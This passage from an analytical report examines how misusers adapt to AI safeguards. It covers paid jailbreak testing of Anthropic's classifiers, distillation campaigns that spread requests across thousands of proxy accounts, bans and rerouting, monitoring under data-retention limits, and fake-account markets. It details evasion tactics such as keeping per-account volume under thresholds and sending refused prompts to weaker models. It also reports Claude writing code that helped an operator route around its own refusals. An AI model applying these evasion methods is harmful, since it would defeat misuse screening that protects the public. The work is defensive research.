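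The models also gave different advice to people with different features, while the theoretical response was the same for everyone in a given setting. Misusers who follow individual advice may therefore look less alike than those who copy a shared recipe, which could make their accounts harder to link.

These are simulations, and nobody tested whether real people would follow the advice or whether it would work against misuse screening. The researchers also asked for advice only once per person and gave the models no feedback. An AI agent that could try something, see the result and adjust would have a considerable advantage. Today's models are also much stronger than the three tested.

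### Paid attempts to defeat Anthropic's classifiers

The most relevant experiments on request classifiers measure how long skilled people need to defeat them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which one classifier examines the user's input and another examines the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which the researchers call a constitution.

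Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced testers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that reliably gets past the safeguards across a whole subject. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no tester got more than six answers. Testers still extracted some harmful information. One report initially looked like a full success, but the researchers traced it to a fault in how they had deployed the system, not in the classifiers. A misuser could exploit either kind of fault, so a provider should test the whole system.

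The hours of testing give a rough lower limit on how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same small chance of producing one, seeing none in *T* hours would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least about *T*/3 hours on average. That is about 1,600 hours for 4,720 hours of testing, or about 1,100 for the lower estimate of 3,242. But an hour from the best tester is far more likely to produce a jailbreak than an hour from a beginner, so a few exceptional people could need much less time.

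The approach could still be broken. When Anthropic put a later version online for a public test in February 2025, a few participants got past all of the test's levels within about a week.

The early version that withstood the invited testers also refused far too many requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 14% for the model alone. The small increase in refusals was measured on this improved version, not on the one that people tested for thousands of hours.

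An increase of even 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. If harmful requests were as rare as misusers in the earlier million-account example, at least 97% of those extra refusals would be of honest requests.

Anthropic's successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), went through a similar test with eight questions. An answer again counted as a success if it earned at least half of an unguarded model's score. To measure testers' effort, the researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifiers, because others may have used their access for unrelated purposes.

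That precaution keeps ordinary use from being counted as testing, which would make a defence look stronger than it is. But it could also exclude skilled testers who rarely trigger the classifiers, and the provider most needs to know how much effort those testers spent. Recording how long each successful tester took would avoid the problem.

### Retraining after a few attacks

A provider can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) was an early test of this strategy. The researchers took a few examples of an attack, generated many similar ones and retrained a classifier on them. Attacks then succeeded much less often, including kinds the classifier had not seen, and refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. The generated examples were important for stopping new variants.

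Anthropic later moved much of this effort to before release. Sharma and colleagues automatically generated varied attacks and included them in the original training data. They can also change the written list of forbidden content and produce new training examples from it. But updates can still take weeks, as they did for Fable 5's biology classifier.

*Rapid Response* measured how well a retrained classifier handled a fixed collection of attacks. Defences often do worse when testers can adapt to them, so a harder test would measure how well the classifier performs after misusers respond to each successive update.

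Repeatedly retraining a rule may improve it at first and then make it worse. In a simulation based on the manipulation costs measured in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues retrained the ordinary rule each time people had responded to it. After about four rounds it performed nearly as well as the manipulation-aware rule, and a team that stopped measuring then would have concluded that retraining worked. With further rounds, performance declined. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually performed worse than it had before any retraining.

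### Higher stakes and longer attacks

Fraudsters can be far more patient than participants in an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg report about someone who studied an African digital lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to work out its algorithm. That person then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

The Kenyan participants each had one phone, one week per rule and at most about $10 to gain. They risked nothing by trying, whereas someone misusing an AI may lose an account or face prosecution. The experiment shows what people will do for a small, certain reward. Its cost estimates may not hold for someone who can spend months preparing or buy extra identities.

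Anthropic's testers had more to gain but still had limited reason to persist. They averaged about 12 hours each. If finding a universal jailbreak took 1,600 hours, the top reward would pay less than $10 an hour, so a skilled tester might sensibly give up long before finding one. A criminal group or a government could value success much more.

Groups can also share what they find. In Kenya, participants faced different rules at the same time, which probably made sharing findings less useful than it would be for misusers who all face the same rule. Anthropic's testers competed for rewards and had little reason to help one another. If a success takes 1,600 hours of work on average and 100 people divide the search equally, they can expect to find one after about 16 hours each, and all 100 can then use it.

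## What AI companies report about banned accounts

Company reports on banned accounts cover criminals, governments, competing AI laboratories and others with more at stake than the participants in experiments. Some also describe what these users did after a ban or a refusal. Anthropic's reports of February and September 2026 give the most detail.

Much of the companies' evidence on how bad actors adapt concerns illicit distillation, in which a laboratory secretly collects the outputs of a competitor's model to train its own. A single distillation request usually looks harmless, so a provider recognises a campaign only when many accounts send thousands of similar requests. These cases therefore test how well providers monitor and link accounts more than how well classifiers screen individual requests.

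### How quickly banned networks recovered

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says that when it bans an account, a new one replaces it. The 20,000 figure counts only accounts running at one time, so it doesn't show how many the service replaced or how long that took.

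The February report gives a precise response time in one case. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to it. MiniMax switched because the new model was a more attractive target, not because of a ban, so the response time shows only how fast a laboratory can change models when it isn't blocked.

In September Anthropic described the largest distillation campaign it had measured, which it attributed to Alibaba. The campaign used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba "quickly shifted its traffic through the second pool". Anthropic does not say how long this took or how much of the traffic recovered. Still, the case suggests that banning one pool may achieve little if the actor has another ready, because redirecting traffic should take much less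 time than creating thousands of accounts.

All three laboratories from the February report appear again in September.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count, but its own proxy service, run through a shell company |

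The table can't show how fast the campaigns grew, because Anthropic gave no dates for the February totals and improved its detection in between. But if the attributions are right, neither public exposure nor Anthropic's countermeasures kept any of the three away for long.

A biology case gives the clearest measurement of how quickly a banned operator adapts. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform's users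 continued to reach Claude through Anthropic's business partners, so some of them may never have lost access.

The operator had regained its access without defeating the classifier. It got around refusals by sending those prompts to other companies' models.

### Trial runs and thinly spread traffic

Another laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, first ran a trial of over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to try to make Claude reveal its internal reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Anthropic does not report how many worked or how long the trial lasted.

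A high block rate offers limited protection against this approach. If safeguards stop 99.9% of 12,000 techniques, 12 still work, and the laboratory can reuse them until the provider notices. But thousands of different attempts at the same goal are easy to notice, and a provider that can link them gets a warning before the main campaign begins.

Linking is harder when a campaign spreads its requests over many accounts. Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison of four campaigns, including those it attributed to Xiaomi and to Zhipu, a Chinese lab known abroad as Z.ai.

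| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million in a day | 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in 10 days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 in 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | 300,000 in 10 days | 6 |

The averages are calculated as if every account was active throughout, and they exclude any traffic the accounts carried for other customers. With those caveats, a limit of 100 requests a day would flag the typical account in the first two campaigns and miss it in the other two. Moonshot used about 20 times as many accounts as Zhipu, so whether an actor can afford to hide by spreading requests across accounts depends on what accounts cost.

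Other signals can reveal a thinly spread campaign. In the February cases, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing, which helped Anthropic connect them. Moonshot used several types of account, and Anthropic found that campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

### Where blocked users went

Zhipu's case is the most direct evidence that safeguards can push misuse onto other models. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's safeguards made the attempts less productive, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers, so Anthropic's stronger safeguards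 had made a competitor the main target.

Displacement can still reduce harm if people end up with a less capable model. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help and would have gained much more from a stronger model. That is the company's own estimate, but it fits what is known about those models' abilities.

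The operator of the biology platform looked for a more capable alternative and rebuilt its service to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Before release, it checked that prompts Claude would refuse never reached Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

Some bad actors took over honest customers' access instead of opening their own accounts. One hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks. The provider's records then point to the victim, and the misuse is mixed in with the victim's normal traffic. Verifying the customer's identity doesn't help, because the customer is who they claim to be.

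Bans also have little effect on systems that no longer need the provider. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with engineering but didn't stop the platform from working. A weapons group in Yemen had also built simulation tools that don't depend on Claude before it was banned. In such cases, how much misusers can finish before the ban matters more than how long they take to adapt.

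Except for one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or the Mythos-class models. Strong safeguards may have pushed misusers towards weaker models, as they did with the bird flu researcher. But Fable was available for only the last part of the period the report covers, and misuse that gets past its safeguards may be harder to detect.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

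Individual cases can't show whether misuse is changing overall. The study of 832 accounts by Guru and colleagues gives better evidence, because it applied the same risk score to a year of bans for malicious cyber activity. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because Anthropic knew enough about their activity to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack techniques. The accounts were therefore not a random sample of misusers, or even of banned misusers. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

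The share of riskier accounts rose from 33% to 56%, or from about one for every two low-risk accounts to about 2.5 for every two. For better detection to explain the whole rise, with no change in misusers' behaviour, riskier accounts would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. That is possible, since investigators concentrate on the most dangerous cases, but it would be a large shift within a year.

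More thorough investigation could also raise the scores, because each score is a sum that grows as investigators find more evidence. If that were the main cause, the median number of techniques they recorded per account would probably have risen too, but it was 16 in both halves.

The kind of help people wanted did change. Requests related to exploring accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9% and those related to automated data theft by 6.2%, while those related to developing tools such as malware fell by 12%. This suggests that at least part of the rise was real, and that misusers were relying on Claude more often once inside a network.

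Even a real rise would not show that misusers were adapting to Anthropic's screening, because more capable models also make more dangerous uses possible. The study treats each account as a separate actor, so it can't show how often banned people came back. Anthropic has since expanded its detection of high-risk behaviour, so a repeat study would probably find a larger share of risky accounts even if misuse stayed the same.

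### Linking accounts to organisations

Because some networks survive bans on individual accounts, Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind proxy accounts and then acts against everything linked to that organisation, rather than banning the accounts one at a time. Its systems can also require users of suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

Linking related accounts can catch ones that would pass any individual check. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was developing software for a drone swarm, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. A provider that judged each account separately would have left those eight open, and the team could have moved the weapons project to one of them. But if a link is mistaken, honest people lose their accounts because of what someone else did. Anthropic publishes no error rate for its attributions.

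Linking accounts also requires records of their activity. Many business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which automated systems checked each request and then discarded it. The biology platform used such a service to hide the content of its requests.

Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on 9 June 2026. This applies even when customers use the models through a cloud provider. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data. By default, Anthropic staff can't read business customers' conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

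People who spread out their requests to avoid detection need more time to finish a project when the provider's records go back further. Suppose a monitoring system recognises a harmful project once its records contain ten related requests. Someone can avoid detection by making only nine requests in each period the records cover. A 90-request project then takes ten days if the records cover one day, and about ten months if they cover 30 days. The project can still succeed, but the extra months give the provider more chances to notice it in other ways.

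### The privacy objection

Many banks and other regulated businesses could not accept the 30-day rule. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they understood the security argument, but storing data with Anthropic meant notifying their own customers and reworking contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents. They accepted the need to review suspicious activity but wanted their own staff to do it.

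Anthropic announced a compromise in September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customers.

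*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the public beta opened on 23 November. Each flag produces a "Safety Case", and the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the case contains no prompts or responses. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stay with that provider.

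This arrangement works well when the customer is the victim, such as when its API key is stolen, because the customer can best tell which activity is its own. It works badly in cases like the biology platform, because a customer that misuses the service, or profits from others' misuse, has a reason to ignore the alert it receives. Much therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible.

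Privacy also makes it harder for Anthropic to learn from attacks. Pogorelec reports that the company does not use the customers' data to train its classifiers. When one of these customers finds a new kind of attack, Anthropic must rely on what the customer tells it and can't add the conversations to its training examples. This could slow retraining, although Anthropic can still learn from its other customers.

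Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how far back the monitoring looks, which determines how much someone could hide by spacing out requests. It is also unclear whether the system can link activity across customers, which it would need to do to detect a proxy network that uses keys stolen from many companies. Anthropic is letting eligible customers use Fable without any data retention until the new system is ready for them, so their traffic gets the older single-request checks.

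OpenAI has developed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. Anthropic's flags go to the customer first. Sending the signal to the provider instead could help when the customer is the one misusing the model, but without the text, OpenAI has little to check the signal against.

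### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft report

OpenAI's reports also describe bad actors who carried on after a refusal or came back after a ban, but they give fewer figures. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later used ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status reports described a wider effort that had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers.

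This may be displacement, but the group could have been using those local models all along. A later report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT even though Chinese models were available. OpenAI says it can't determine why. If misusers value the quality of a US model enough, they may keep trying to return to it even when other models have weaker safeguards.

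One group in that report prepared for enforcement. Its planning documents recommended having backup accounts and keeping accounts' activity separate to avoid signs of coordination. Those plans concerned Facebook, not ChatGPT, but they resemble Alibaba's use of a second pool.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that came back after a ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI also told Anthropic about returning users on its platform, which led Anthropic to a Kenyan political campaign on Claude. It isn't clear whether the people behind that campaign moved to Claude because of OpenAI's bans or had used both services from the start. Either way, a company that shares what it knows about banned users can make it harder for them to move to another service.

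In other cases OpenAI reports only its own response. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a Cambodian scam network that the company banned after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the scammers to regain access, but does not report whether they tried or succeeded.

More recently, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a Russian operation with a fake research centre and an Iranian one with fake journalists. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), real employees in Latin America appear to have produced much of the Russian centre's published research, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. An operation like that can continue some of its work after losing access to AI, even if it never adapts to the screening.

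Anthropic cites related findings from Google and Microsoft. Like Anthropic, Google has reported distillation attempts, which it began tracking earlier in 2026. A Microsoft report from July describes the same method of data theft and malware delivery that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. These findings support parts of Anthropic's account, but they don't provide a second measurement of how quickly banned users return.

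### How far to trust these reports

The accused laboratories may dispute Anthropic's claims, and outsiders can't easily verify them. Anthropic bases its attributions on evidence such as IP addresses and request metadata, most of which it keeps private. Even if the traffic came from people at a laboratory, the records may not show whether its management approved. Anthropic also competes with these firms, and in its February report it cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

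Some of the evidence is more credible because it embarrasses the company that published it. Anthropic had little reason to invent an operator who returned within days of a ban, or to say falsely that Claude had helped build the system for routing around its own refusals. The claim that Zhipu gave up on Fable deserves more caution, because it makes Anthropic's newest safeguards look strong.

A more general problem is that the reports can include only the misusers that companies caught. Suppose a provider bans 100 groups and 60 return, but it recognises only 20 of them. It may conclude that most of its bans worked. If its detection improves and it recognises 40 out of 60, its bans will seem less effective even though the misusers haven't changed. The groups it misses are probably also the ones that adapted best.

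The totals are also hard to interpret. OpenAI says it disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but it can't know how many it missed. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and has never publicly described most of them. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts equals less than 0.05% of that total. The published cases show that some actors can return within days or move to another model, but not how common either response is.

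A company could answer part of that question from its own records. For every network it bans, it could publish how much traffic the network sent before the ban, when the company first saw the same actor again, and how much of that traffic had returned by then. It could also count the networks it never saw again, though some of those would have learned to hide.

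## Prices and recovery times in markets for fake accounts

Outsiders can buy fake accounts and check whether they work, even though they can't see how often banned users return to an AI provider. More than ten years ago, with help from Twitter and Google, researchers bought and tested fake accounts on both services and recorded how sellers fared after each company tightened its defences.

### What a price measures

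Sellers of fake accounts compete, so their prices tend to stay close to the cost of opening an account. If a provider adds a sign-up step that costs sellers two cents to pass, the price should rise by about two cents. If the price later falls, sellers have probably found a cheaper way to pass the step.

Buyers also lose money on accounts that stop working. If an account sells for *P*, and a share *s* of accounts last as long as the buyer needs them, each usable account costs

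*P*/*s*.

A purge that disables 90% of the sellers' stock makes usable accounts ten times as expensive, even if no seller changes the list price. The sellers' adaptation time is how long *s*, the share of accounts that still work, takes to recover.

### Twitter accounts at four cents each

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues tracked 27 merchants from June 2012 to April 2013 and bought 121,027 Twitter (now X) accounts at a median price of four cents each. Merchants filled 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three days. No merchant raised a price by more than three cents, which the researchers attributed to sellers facing little pressure.

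Some sign-up steps affected the price. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without one, a difference of about 1.7 cents per account. Twitter also made some merchants solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, and 92% of those attempts failed. At that rate, merchants needed only about 12 or 13 attempts per account, and each attempt cost so little that the accounts still sold for cents.

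Merchants could also stockpile accounts. A typical account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one merchant's accounts were nearly a year old. Twitter mostly detected spam accounts by their behavior, so it eventually suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed inactive. It suspended 57% of those bought from sellers on the freelance site Fiverr and 5% of those from merchants with their own web shops, who took more care to keep their accounts from being linked.

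### The purge and the two weeks after it

Thomas and colleagues used the accounts they bought to build a classifier that recognised how each merchant registered accounts. It found several million more, which Twitter suspended. They estimated that this removed 95% of the merchants' accounts and that over 99.99% of the suspensions were correct. The accuracy estimate relies partly on how few honest owners appealed, so it may miss those who gave up their accounts without appealing.

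The researchers immediately ordered more accounts from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stockpiles. Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts that arrived. One web shop temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts, and another merchant wrote, "Don't know what twitter has done". Two weeks later the researchers bought 6,879 more accounts, and 54% of those were already suspended, so the working share had risen from 10% to 46%.

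Counting the accounts that didn't work, a buyer paying the median price of four cents per account spent about 40 cents for each working one just after the purge and about nine cents two weeks later. List prices did not rise noticeably, so anyone tracking only those would have missed the purge.

The two-week recovery time mostly reflects how fast merchants could restock. Twitter had applied the classifier to past registrations and was still working on adding it to the sign-up process, so merchants could sell new accounts without first working out how the classifier had detected the old ones. If the classifier had run at sign-up, they would have had to work that out, and recovery might have taken longer.

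If Twitter could have repeated the purge every two weeks with the same effect, and the share of purchased accounts that worked had risen steadily between purges, that share would have averaged 28%. Each working account would then have cost about 14 cents, more than three times the list price. Keeping the cost that high would have required the classifier to keep recognising new accounts, and the researchers did not expect it to stay accurate once merchants adapted.

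Before the purge, most merchants rarely changed how they registered accounts. When they did, around October and January, several changed at about the same time. Thomas and colleagues suspected that these merchants shared software or resold one another's accounts. A provider that recognises one merchant's accounts may therefore also catch those of several others.

### Phone-verified Google accounts

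Thomas, McCoy and others then studied Google accounts that sellers had verified by phone. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), they bought 4,695 of these accounts over ten months and examined a sample of 300,000 with Google's help.

The slides *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* list prices of $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. Every account in the first batch worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. If that rate applied at every price, each account that lasted the month cost $0.27 to $1.56, about three times the list price.

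During the study, the market price of fake accounts fell by 30% to 40%. Sellers had found a supply of almost free phone numbers, which removed most of the cost that phone verification was supposed to impose. The timing is consistent with these numbers causing the fall, but doesn't prove that they did. In January 2014 Google blocked some of them and limited other frequently abused numbers to one account each. The price then returned to its earlier level.

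Google had restored the cost of passing its check, but sellers changed phone number suppliers within about three months. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, the most abused phone carrier supplied 12% of the numbers, down from 80%, and some numbers came from services the researchers had not seen before.

Google's restrictions also show how to make bulk abuse more expensive without shutting out honest users. Even at the most abused carrier, 41% of the activity was legitimate, and at the next seven carriers it was at least 91%. Banning all eight carriers would have blocked many honest people. Most of them need only one account, so a limit of one account per phone number has little effect on them but greatly raises a bulk seller's costs.

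The slides recommend using the price of fake accounts as an early warning that a defence is failing. A fall in price can reveal that someone has found a new way past a check, even when the provider doesn't recognise the accounts that used it.

### Attack and response cycles

*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes this contest as a cycle of four phases: attackers launch an attack, the defender detects it, the defence works for a while, and the attackers then change their approach. The defender tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. One way is to hide the response, so that attackers take longer to notice that their attack has stopped working.

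By contrast, merchants and buyers could see at once that the accounts Twitter purged no longer worked. Twitter could have hidden its action by leaving the accounts open but limiting what they could do. Buyers might then have kept paying for accounts of little use to them.

The table compares the Twitter and Google cases with the timed cases from earlier sections.

| Change that triggered the adaptation | What happened next | Time |
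|---|---|---|
| Twitter suspended merchants' accounts, 2013 | Working share of new purchases rose from 10% to 46% | Two weeks |
| Google restricted abused phone numbers, 2014 | Sellers delivered accounts verified with other numbers | About three months or less |
| Researchers in Kenya disclosed a scoring rule to phone users | 75% of the changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction | About six days or less |
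| Anthropic opened a classifier to public attack, 2025 | A few participants passed every level | About a week |
| Anthropic banned a biology platform's accounts, 2026 | The operator regained access | Days |
| The same ban | The operator was developing the platform on subscriptions under new identities | Weeks |

Several of these times are upper limits. The Google sellers may have changed suppliers long before April, when the researchers next bought accounts. None of the cases gives a time for full recovery, and the Twitter market had only partly recovered when the measurements ended.

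Even so, most of these recovery times are no longer than the weeks Anthropic needed to retrain its biology classifier, so a provider can't count on responding faster than the market recovers.

### What phone verification costs now

Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the price of phone verification every day across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to their Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a typical verification costs around 50 cents.

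The average price of SMS verification for a fake account over the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. SIM cards cost more in Japan and Australia, and photo ID rules make them harder to get. Prices also vary by platform. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* reports that verification with a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X, a difference the researchers attribute to stricter vetting by messaging apps.

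Someone who only needs an account will use a phone number from whichever country is cheapest. The high price of Japanese numbers therefore offers little protection to a provider that treats Russian or British numbers the same way. The provider could demand more evidence from users with numbers from cheap countries, but most of the people affected would be honest users who live there.

The index doesn't measure how long the resulting accounts last. A platform might disable many of them within days, in which case a usable account costs much more than the verification. Demand also affects the prices. The researchers found that verifications for Telegram and WhatsApp seemed to get more expensive in countries about to hold national elections, probably because more people wanted fake accounts for influence operations. A provider could easily mistake such a rise for the effect of its own defences.

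### Prices of AI accounts

No study appears to have repeated the Twitter experiment with AI accounts, but several sources give prices.

| What the buyer gets | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter account | 2012–2013 | $0.04 (median) |
| Phone-verified Google account | 2013–2014 | $0.085–0.50 |
| Phone verification only, any platform | 2025 | About $0.50 |
| Account opened by a hired person | 2026 | $12–15 |
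| Stolen login for an AI service | Early 2025 or before | $15 |

The price for hired help with online accounts in general comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), which built a scenario from real job offers on a marketplace where AI agents pay people to do tasks. The $15 price for a stolen login comes from the security company eSentire, which found more than 400 sales a day, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*.

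An AI account can be worth far more than $15. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes two victims of theft, one billed $25,000 and the other nearly $1 million. Kirk also found a reseller with almost 900 active users that ran on free $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service. Other cloud and AI companies offer start-ups credits of up to $350,000. At one AI video company with a free trial, Kirk's team logged over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of fraud and so benefits if customers find the problem alarming.

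Resellers sometimes charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. A provider can make this unprofitable by banning accounts before resellers recover what they paid for them. Suppose a reseller pays $15 for an account with $100 of free credit and sells the usage at a 70% discount. The full credit brings in $30, so the reseller breaks even once customers have used half of it. At an 80% discount, customers have to use three quarters. At 90%, the reseller loses money even if the account is never banned. Anyone who charges that little must be getting accounts for less than $15, stealing access or selling something other than the advertised model.

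A provider can thus hurt resellers by banning accounts before the credit runs out, or by releasing the credit in smaller amounts as an account builds up a record of normal use. Neither would do much against stolen accounts, because the victim pays for the usage.

### When cheap access isn't the real model

Resold access to AI models has a quality problem that Twitter accounts don't, because buyers can't easily tell which model is answering them. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 resellers with the official GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In the first round, it found differences in behaviour at seven of the ten cheap resellers, but at only two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, a gap that large could still be chance (*p* = 0.07). The differences also don't prove that a reseller substituted another model, since changed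 instructions or settings could have the same effect.

An earlier audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 models sold by three resellers. Eleven failed a test of whether their answers came from the advertised model. Of the 17 resellers the researchers identified, four had closed by the time they finished the paper. The paper doesn't report why, so the closures may have had nothing to do with enforcement.

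If a reseller secretly supplies a weaker model, the help a misuser gets is less dangerous, and the low price is weak evidence of how hard it is to get past the real model's screening. A provider that wants to learn from these prices therefore has to test what it buys, as the Twitter researchers did with each merchant's accounts.

Some people bypass resellers and use free software that turns a provider's free web access into a service that other programs can call. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 such projects, 93% of them created in 2026. That suggests rapid growth, although some older projects may have disappeared before the study. About 19% of the connections the researchers traced could choose or switch between several accounts. Ninety projects shared code with others, so an adaptation in one could spread to many, as seems to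 have happened among the Twitter merchants.

Providers may also lose revenue when they ban accounts. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti estimated that Anthropic earned $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion from January to September 2026 from customers it later banned, as reported in Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026). The estimate depends on the assumption that these customers brought in 5% to 7% of revenue. If it is even roughly right, prompt bans are expensive for the provider.

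### What carries over to AI accounts

The method should also work well for AI accounts. Resellers of US models in China advertise openly, according to *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and colleagues, 2026), so a provider could buy accounts regularly and record the price, the share still working after a day, a week and a month, and how quickly sellers restock after a purge. At the median price, all the accounts in the Twitter study would have cost about $5,000. A thousand AI accounts at $15 each would cost $15,000. A large AI company could afford that, though the money would go to the people it is trying to stop.

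The finding that sellers can restock within weeks probably applies here too, at least where opening an account takes little more than an email address and a phone number. Anthropic similarly reports that banned proxy networks replace their accounts.

The prices that deter spammers are a poor guide to what would deter AI misuse. A spammer needs thousands of accounts and earns little from each, so raising the cost of a working account from four cents to 40 cents could ruin the business. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only one account and would hardly notice paying $150 instead of $15.

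Operators of even large AI campaigns can afford to replace many accounts. Replacing all 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's campaign would have cost about $81,000 at $15 each, or $807,000 at ten times that price. A laboratory that trains its own frontier models could pay either amount. A $15 identity is much closer to the $5 case in the earlier identity-cost calculation than to the $200 case, so secrecy alone would add little protection.

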